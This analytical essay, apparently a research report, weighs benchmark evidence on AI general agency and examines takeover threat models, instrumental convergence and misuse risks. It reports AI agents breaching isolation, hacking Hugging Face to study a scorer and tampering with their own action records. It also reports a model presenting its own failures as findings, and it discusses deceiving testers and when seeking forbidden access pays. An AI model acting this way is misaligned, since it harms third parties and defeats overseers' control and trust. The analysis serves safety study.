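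Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, and the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of them. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the software around the models for the summer tests. Each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project, The Decoder reports. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it. The Decoder adds that none of the three Fable 5 results the Center displayed would have passed as finished work.

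This is some of the best evidence that ability spreads beyond checkable tasks. Reed could reply that AI companies now train models on this kind of work too, with people or AI models as graders, and that he would expect fast improvement once they start. He would then be conceding a good deal, because it means companies can create useful practice in fields without exact checks. But the index doesn't test general agency, because a client has already decided what to make, written the brief and supplied the files, and the job ends on delivery.

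### Work inside organizations

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The October test covered 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

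The AI models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

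*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last weakness may be the most significant, because an agent that can't recognize better work has no good way to improve its own.

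The sceptics are right that every task still needed a person. But Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task that AI masters, AI will fail all the remaining tasks however good it gets.

A model with an average score of 82% can also still fail most tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same independent probability. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it does so about 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Strict pass rates can therefore stay very low for a long time and then rise quickly.

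Several other tests use this strict scoring or unusually hard tasks. AA-Briefcase simulates office projects lasting several weeks, with relevant facts scattered among thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Fable 5, the best model in August, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including law, chip design and materials science, and the best scored 12%. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix reports that no model passed even a quarter of them and that every leading agent scored zero on the hardest tier.

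These scores are low partly because benchmark makers look for tasks that models fail, since a test that models already pass is of little use for tracking progress. Epoch AI notes that the creators of APEX-Agents, an office benchmark, used language models to help make its tasks harder, and that it is unclear how well the tasks still represent real work. A low score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of a large gap in ordinary work.

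High scores can also mislead. Mercor, which sells training data, compared models on a public set of work tasks and on its own extended version of it.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

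The model with the lowest score on the public tasks had the highest on Mercor's. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but not so easily why the ranking changed. Some of the models may have practised on tasks very like the public ones, which would support Reed's premise that practice helps most with what a model has practised. Still, scores around 60% on less familiar work are far from a complete failure to transfer skills. Mercor has an interest in the result because it sells the kind of data that would close the gap between the two sets of scores.

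### How agents do at AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks assigned by its own researchers without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents.

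METR commonly describes an agent by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of very roughly two or three hours at real research in October. Mollick describes much longer jobs. He writes in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026) that Fable 5 worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long, and in *The Overhang* (2026) that the models of September could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". The guidance probably explains much of the difference, because a person who writes a detailed specification has already done some of the planning.

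The success rates at different lengths are also evidence about whether errors build up. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, their success rate on tasks twice as long would be the square of their rate on the shorter ones. They succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, so they would succeed on 21% of the longer ones, but OpenAI observed 35%. Either the agents recover from some of their mistakes, or researchers give them only the easier long tasks.

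Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. These results don't fit a simple version of the view that AI excels at checkable tasks, because monitoring seems to require judgement, while the work agents did worse at is programming. This may be because monitoring is repetitive, whereas the code has to stay fast and correct on many machines at once, which an ordinary test can't confirm. OpenAI says humans "are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

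### Unfamiliar games

General agency requires coping with settings that nobody has explained. ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. When the foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

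By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). The foundation's Greg Kamradt says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that even the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels.

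The setup affects a model's score because it changes what earlier material the model can use. OpenAI had already raised the score of another model, GPT-5.6, with two settings that kept its earlier reasoning available from step to step and compacted older material to take up less of the input. MindStudio, which sells AI software, accepts that such a setup may resemble real use, but objects that OpenAI's launch chart compared its adapted result with older models' results under less favourable conditions. MindStudio also reports the ARC Prize team's caution that a full score doesn't prove general intelligence.

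These results weaken Chollet's position more than anyone else's, because he thinks language models lack the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and his own foundation built the test. They also support the idea that good memory systems can make up for fixed weights, at least in a game. Byrnes could answer that the rules of a small game fit into notes, while 20 years of expertise would not. Reed could answer that a company can generate thousands of similar games for practice. Both answers are reasonable, but neither man's argument gave reason to expect a rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

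Models have also improved fast at longer games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Reed used a different card game to illustrate the gap between writing about a task and doing it. That gap can evidently close quickly, though a game that is clearly won or lost is also easy to practise.

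### An attempt to start a business

Running a business comes closer to general agency than any of these tests. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced the service's first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. It then began setting up scheduled tasks and asked permission to send records requests to local governments.

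Mollick stopped it there. He would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester, but he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor service. The plan assumed that some of the infrastructure would be easy to create, and he didn't know how well the model would handle sales. The model estimated its chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick thinks a few hours of human work a week might fill the gaps.

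The trial shows that a model can turn a vague goal into a plausible plan and begin to carry it out with little help. Drexler's critics would not have found that ability in a mere tool a few years ago. The trial provides no evidence on whether a model can do the harder part of general agency, which is keeping a project going for months after the first plan fails.

In another experiment, Mollick asked the model to turn a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an enjoyable website. The model covered 35 major works and used critic agents and fact-checkers to review its text, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the next was a childish game in which visitors rang bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it detected none of them on its own. Mollick says he can't always tell whether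 such a failure comes from the model's weakness, a difference in taste, or his own vague instructions. He calls the model "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which leaves out most actual jobs.

### Measuring unevenness

A single measure of jaggedness would make such impressions easier to compare. Morris and colleagues propose an index, on which Gemini 3 Pro was less jagged than its predecessor across mathematics and visual puzzles.

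That result depends on the choice of tasks. If we add a third task, such as running a shop, at which both models are two standard deviations below the human average, the older model's index becomes 1.70 and the newer one's 1.76. The newer model is then the more jagged one. AI can therefore become less even across the tasks people care about while its scores on the tasks they test become more even.

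Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose the tasks. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short and based on psychology, but may miss abilities that people lack. A list of practical skills is easier for users to understand, but can have thousands of items. The tasks that people already give AI show its economic effects, but only after those effects have occurred. The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline consists of expert competitors, and a comparison with average adults would make the models look much more uneven.

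Another approach is to ask whether one general factor explains most of the differences between models. Epoch's Capabilities Index assumes that a single number is a useful summary. It gives each model *m* an ability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and fits them to an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)))

Here *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If one factor explained all the scores, a model with a higher *C* would do better on every benchmark.

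The leading models have different strengths even when their overall scores are close. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the overall index, yet they were 17 points apart on the tasks of Epoch's staff. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. A general factor probably explains most of the difference between an old model and a new one, since new models are usually better at nearly everything, but it explains much less of the difference between current rivals.

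Even a very strong general factor would not rule out the narrow scenario. Suppose three successive models score 60, 80 and 95 in mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 at running a shop. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains nearly all the differences between the models, even though the last one is still excellent at mathematics and very bad at running a shop.

### How fast the gaps are closing

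*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mollick wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last. The size of a gap between models and people is a poor guide to how long it will last. In early 2026, ARC-AGI-3 showed one of the largest gaps, and it closed faster than most.

One way to compare how fast scores improved is to convert each score into odds, meaning successes per failure, and calculate how long the odds took to double. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose 27-fold in 13 months, from 6 successes and 234 failures to 99 successes and 141 failures. The table treats every score as a success rate, which is only approximately right for ARC-AGI-3.

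| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | Under 1 month |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 2.7 months |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 4.6 months |

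AI improved fastest on the tidiest test and slowest on real research, as Reed would expect. But researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress at OpenAI look slower than it was. All four rates are fast, and if they continued, AI would reach 95% on the Remote Labor Index around the end of 2027 and on the two-to-four-hour research tasks in mid-2028.

Two scores can't establish a trend, and the last few tasks in a set may be much harder than the rest. But progress shows no sign of slowing yet. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's overall index, higher than the earlier trend for such models predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. For the narrow scenario to hold, either progress on these tests must slow soon or the tests must not measure the abilities that matter for general agency. The second is quite plausible,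 because none of the tests in the table requires an agent to work on one goal for months.

### What would favour each view

The following results, if they came by the end of 2028, would do more to settle the argument than AI proofs of more famous theorems, which would do little because all sides now expect them.

| View | Would gain support if | Would lose support if |
|---|---|---|
| AI excels only where it can practise and be checked | Models improve in each new field only after companies collect practice data there, and still do much worse on private tests than on public ones | A model does expert work in a field such as negotiation before anyone has built practice tasks for it |
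| Today's methods lack a kind of learning that agents need | Agents match professionals on projects lasting a week, but are no better at a job after six months than after one | A language model masters a field that its developers removed from its training data, or keeps improving at one job for a year |
| AI will be many tools and services | Firms whose managers choose the projects do as well as firms that leave the choice to one AI system | Firms that give one AI system a standing instruction to make money regularly do better |
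| General agency arrives anyway | Agents run profitable businesses for a year in several unfamiliar industries, with minutes of human attention a month | AI does most AI research unaided, but its results on projects lasting months barely improve |

Some of these results would fit more than one view. For example, if agents got no better at a job over six months, the cause could be a missing algorithm or a lack of practice at long jobs. Researchers could distinguish these causes by giving a model extensive practice at jobs lasting months and then moving it to an unfamiliar one. Reed's account would be supported if the model improved only at the kinds of job it had practised, and Byrnes's if it failed to improve even at those.

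Mollick's experiment would be worth finishing, but one business is not enough, because most human founders also fail and luck matters a great deal. To reliably distinguish a 20% success rate from a 40% one, the range the model itself estimated, researchers would need to follow about 80 businesses run by AI and 80 run by people. They would also need to record every time a person helped the AI, because a few hours of help a week could supply the ability it lacks.

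## Which dangers depend on general agency

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. The best-known one for advanced AI is a takeover, in which AI systems gain so much power that people can never take it back. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith set out this threat model as six premises and gave each a probability, so readers can see which steps fail if AI lacks general agency.

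### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith estimates how likely each premise is to hold by 2070, assuming the ones before it do.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
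| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

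Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact figure of 5%. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

If nobody can build such systems, the first probability is zero, and so is the product. Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 8% if somebody can. The product stays at zero only while AI remains narrow. If that lasted until 2036, the full argument could still apply during the 34 years before 2070. But the delay could be valuable, because researchers would have longer to learn how to build agents that don't seek power, which would make the third premise less likely.

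The zero also applies only to this route. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people and those in which AI has bad objectives but does not seek power. He adds that systems that lack one or more of the three properties might seek power too. Removing the first premise does not make any of these dangers less likely.

Which premise fails depends on why AI stays narrow. If today's methods fall short and nobody finds better ones, the first premise fails. If separate tools can do all the valuable work, the second fails. This possibility is the main reason Carlsmith gives that premise a probability no higher than 80%. If governments ban general agents, the first two premises may both be true, and safety depends on nobody breaking the ban.

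The first premise could still be true in the narrow scenario, because a system could have all three properties during one assignment and still lack general agency. Such a system would be less likely to satisfy the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. A system attempting a takeover would face people who froze its accounts, switched off its computers and changed their defences, perhaps for years. If it couldn't recover from unexpected setbacks, it would probably lose. Even causing $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of taking permanent control of humanity.

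### Wanting power and trying to get it

The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that this idea combines the claim that most agents would find power useful if they had it with the claim that most agents would find it rational to pursue power. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing power means giving up other things and may fail. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

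Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asking which choices it would make more often than chance. He finds a bias towards leaving less to luck, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. But developers train agents to finish difficult tasks rather than selecting their desires at random, and extra access or money often helps with those tasks.

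Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how much power an AI system would seek. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument that AI systems would take over has to show that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

An agent's abilities affect how often it is worth pursuing power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that can't keep a shop going for a year has no such chance. But it might still gain from a small amount of extra power. Suppose its only goal is to finish a task, and people will stop it if they catch it seeking access it shouldn't have.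 Seeking access then improves its chances if

*q* × *s*₁ > *s*₀

where *q* is the chance of getting the access without being caught, *s*₁ is the chance of finishing the task with it, and *s*₀ is the chance of finishing without it. If access would raise the chance of finishing from 90% to 99%, the attempt is worthwhile only if *q* is above 91%. If the agent has just a 2% chance without access, the attempt is worthwhile whenever *q* is above about 2%. A weak agent therefore has little reason to seek power when it can do its job honestly, but a strong reason when the job is close to impossible.

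A task's length also limits how much power is useful for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a coffee-fetching machine that needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. Broader goals make power useful on a much larger scale and for much longer. In the narrow scenario, agents would mostly have limited assignments, so they would have reason to seek limited power for a limited time.

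### An intelligence explosion without general agents

A rapid intelligence explosion is the extreme case of AI improving AI, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people. Carlsmith gives little weight to such an explosion in his argument, so on his account a takeover could happen without one.

In the narrow scenario, this feedback loop can start and run for a while, but the scenario ends by definition if the loop produces general agents. The scenario therefore postpones an explosion that leads to superhuman agents, but still allows rapid improvement in mathematics, programming or biology. That improvement would probably be slower than a full explosion, because people would still have to choose the questions and judge the results.

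Fast progress at a few tasks could be dangerous even if it never led to general agency. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

The first term stands for the abilities of AI systems at time *t* that could have serious consequences. The second stands for people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap *G* grows whenever the first rises faster than the second. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the formula is only shorthand, and a growing gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate. But the gap can grow without AI being better than people at everything. If AI became ten times faster at finding flaws in software and companies repaired them no faster than before, their customers would be in more danger,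 even if the AI acted only when asked.

### Deception that lasts for years

Carlsmith expects developers' ordinary testing before release to reveal many dangerous systems, unless the systems deceive their testers. The most worrying kind is long-term deception, in which a model behaves well during training and testing, and perhaps for years after release, because it has other aims that it can pursue better later.

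Carlsmith regards this as fairly specific behaviour, because it requires that the model have aims beyond its current task, that it stand to gain enough from being in use, and that nobody notice what it is doing. A system without general agency could find this hard. It would have to judge, in an unfamiliar situation, that the time had come to act, and then carry out a complicated plan against people trying to stop it. The danger is therefore smaller in the narrow scenario, but it remains.

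A model could deceive its testers consistently even without continual learning. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from one conversation to the next, but all its copies start with the same weights. If one copy would recognize a test and decide to behave well, the others probably would too, without having to remember a plan. Acting on its other aims would be harder for such a model than deceiving its testers.

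Short-term deception requires much less agency. A model with information about how its work will be scored can cheat and hide it, even if it has no aims beyond a good score. Punishing the cheating that people notice may not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing power-seeking in this way could inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. The narrow scenario therefore barely reduces the risk of this kind of deception.

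### How much agency is enough

A system can have some degree of general agency, although this analysis has so far treated it as something a system either has or lacks. Carlsmith says explicitly that strategic awareness comes in degrees. Agents too weak to take over the world might still do a great deal of damage, and the July 2026 hack by agents that OpenAI was testing is a good example. This is the most serious objection to taking comfort from the narrow scenario.

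OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, meant to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some of them gained access to its servers. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

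The agents' main motive was to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete in the required way. The agents had found a way to work out the correct answers, but their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. Of 100 sampled agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. About 60 joined mainly for that reason, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using the check they expected, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

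This behaviour fits the calculation about access. An agent with an impossible task has almost nothing to lose by taking risks. METR could not identify any long-term goals in these agents, which sought passwords and access to other computers because these might help them pass a test.

They nevertheless showed a good deal of agency. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Another was running out of its allotted computation, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with much more left. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. Agents often understood messages from each other that seemed too short to make sense, which METR thinks may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models. The project could therefore outlast any one agent, although none had lasting memory of its own.

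The agents were also much less capable than this description might suggest. They misunderstood how the test worked, were sometimes confident in patterns that did not exist, and did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

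Thorstad argues that language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes found in older examples. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. A model's explanation of why something is wrong is weak evidence that it won't do it, though. The agents in the July attack often recognized that what they were doing was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found at most six cases in which an agent considered reporting the activity to people, and none did.

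The evidence on deception is more reassuring. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records were interested in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% made small alterations. They aimed to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. METR is less certain of this than it would like to be. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR used one of the models that had taken part in the attack to analyse it, and could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

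Other agents have done similar things. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

If agency comes in degrees, a takeover by weaker agents is less likely but still possible. Suppose that systems with limited agency are enough to make Carlsmith's first premise certain, but that their weaknesses halve the probability of the fourth premise, to 32.5%, and cut the fifth from 40% to 10%. With these invented figures, the overall risk is about 1%, much lower than the 8% for more capable agents but still far too high to ignore.

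### Disasters that need little competence

How capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on how well people respond. Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that most takeover stories feature a brilliant AI because they assume its human opponents are reasonably competent. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He thinks researchers should pay more attention to scenarios in which governments and companies make elementary mistakes and the AI is only slightly better than people at the relevant tasks and cannot rapidly improve itself.

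He gives examples of such mistakes. A programming error at OpenAI once reversed a training signal, and the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages. He then imagines worse mistakes. A government might order a company to switch off its safety measures, a company might reject a precaution because it raised costs by 2%, or people might openly help a dangerous AI because they found it exciting or profitable.

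OpenAI's actions before the July attack support his view of human competence. According to METR, agents were leaving one another messages in June, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, dealt with the weakness it had found and let experiments restart on July 7. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Kendiukhov is less convincing about how such failures would lead to human extinction. One reader replied that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without rapid self-improvement, and that a smaller one might prevent anything worse by wrecking the laboratories and chip factories that AI development depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many different places and conditions, so an argument for extinction must explain why rescue, survival and recovery would all fail. Kendiukhov's examples make large accidents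 more plausible, but they do not explain this.

His systems also have some agency. In one of his scenarios, AI systems with bad goals work slowly on a dangerous virus with human sympathizers, who can supply whatever planning the AI lacks. *Slopworld 2035* describes a fictional disaster caused by AI that is less intelligent than people. The AI in that story needs no plan, because the disaster results from hype, greed and overconfidence.

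### What each danger requires

General agency matters most for dangers that require an AI system to keep outwitting people over a long period. Others require only persistence, access and a badly chosen objective, which can be as ordinary as a test score. Persistence can come from one agent that runs for days or from many that pass on their work.

| Danger | What the AI needs | Effect of the narrow scenario |
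|---|---|---|
| Permanent takeover | General agency, or something close to it | Disappears if AI has too little agency, but only while the scenario lasts |
| Intelligence explosion that produces superhuman agents | Skill at AI research, and the discovery of what agents lack | Postponed |
| Very fast progress at a few dangerous tasks | Skill at AI research, with people choosing the problems | Weakens |
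| Deception over months or years | Lasting aims, and the ability to act on them at the right time | Weakens |
| Cheating and hiding it | Some knowledge of how people or programs score the work | Remains |
| Large break-ins by agents on an assignment | Persistence, access and a badly chosen objective | Remains |
| Accidents in important systems | Access, and people who trust the AI too much | Remains |

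The agents that attacked Hugging Face had all three ingredients. They could reach the internet, some could run for days, and many had been given a target score that they could not reach without cheating. OpenAI could have changed any of these without knowing how far away general agency was.

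## Narrow superhuman tools in the hands of attackers

An AI system with no aims of its own can still contribute to a catastrophe if its user has bad aims. The user can supply planning and strategic awareness, two of Carlsmith's three properties, so the system needs only the third, advanced capability. In the narrow scenario, it would have that capability in several dangerous fields, including code-breaking, biology and hacking.

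### When people do the planning

Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It works out that people could switch it off and that their bodies contain useful matter, so it kills them.

In a variant of the original story, the machine cannot plan and does not understand power, but it keeps its technical skill. It designs factories, breaks into computers and writes propaganda better than anyone alive, but only when asked. A man who wants to rule the world divides his project into jobs the machine can do, decides how to respond when a job goes wrong or someone resists, and hides the project from the police. As he gets richer, he puts more copies of the machine to work. If he succeeds, everyone else loses power permanently, as in the original.

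The altered story shows that a catastrophe is possible when a person does the planning and a machine supplies the capability, but not that it is likely. Bostrom's machine is smarter than all its opponents, whereas this man is no smarter than his, and they may have similar machines. He would probably also need accomplices, any of whom could report him. A more ordinary precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The worm had no aims, and people spent years choosing the target, gathering intelligence and planning the attack.

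Someone might object that the man and his machine together have all of Carlsmith's properties, so the story only moves the agency around. That is true, but where the agency sits makes a practical difference. Police can arrest a person, and laws can deter one. A person who directs machines must also send instructions, buy computing power and recruit help, and investigators can notice all of this. Most importantly, a person has limited attention. If each system needs a decision every *T* hours, and each decision takes *d* hours, one person can direct at most

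*N* = *T* / *d*

systems. With a five-minute decision every hour, the limit is 12. With one every 40 hours, it is 480. Human attention is therefore a good safeguard against tools that need constant guidance and a poor one against agents that can work alone for days, even if those agents fall far short of general agency. It is no safeguard at all when a machine needs to succeed only once, as when it finds a new way to break a code.

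AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that weaken another objection, that dangerous tools are nothing new. Anyone who has a copy of an AI system can make another almost for free, and a single system may help with many kinds of attack. The first difference applies equally to narrow systems, but the second is weaker for them because a narrow system might be brilliant at chemistry and useless at deception.

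Research on making AI agents safe would not by itself prevent misuse, because an agent that faithfully does what its user wants would also serve a malicious user. That requires control over who can use a system and for what, which is separate from giving the system good objectives. Fully autonomous AI may still prove the greater danger in the long run, but even then misuse would deserve attention because it could come first.

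The hardest objection to answer is that humanity could recover even if a person with a powerful tool killed millions, as might happen. Permanent rule by one person or a small group would count as an existential catastrophe even if most people survived, but establishing it would take much more than a successful attack. Whether an attack could do lasting damage to humanity depends on the field in which the tool is used.

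### Cryptography

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone can intercept. An eavesdropper could work out the key, but only by solving a mathematical problem that would take far too long with any known method. Nobody has proved that these problems are that hard, but cryptographers trust them because talented people have tried for decades to solve them and failed.

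A faster method could be written down as text, so anyone who obtained the text could use it, and nobody could erase the knowledge. An AI mathematician would not need a connection to any bank, or any ability to carry out a plan, to find one. Superhuman ability in pure mathematics can therefore endanger security, even though it looks like the most harmless of AI's superhuman abilities.

Most systems now in use rely on the difficulty of either factoring very large numbers, as RSA does, or solving a problem involving elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted two lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

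AI had already shown some ability to attack such systems in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. It also describes an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

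On November 30, Anthropic published a collection of results about lattices. The most prominent was a method that a quantum computer could use to attack certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a lattice whose components have size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, which is much slower than exponential growth. If we ignore constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, compared with 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for an exponential method.

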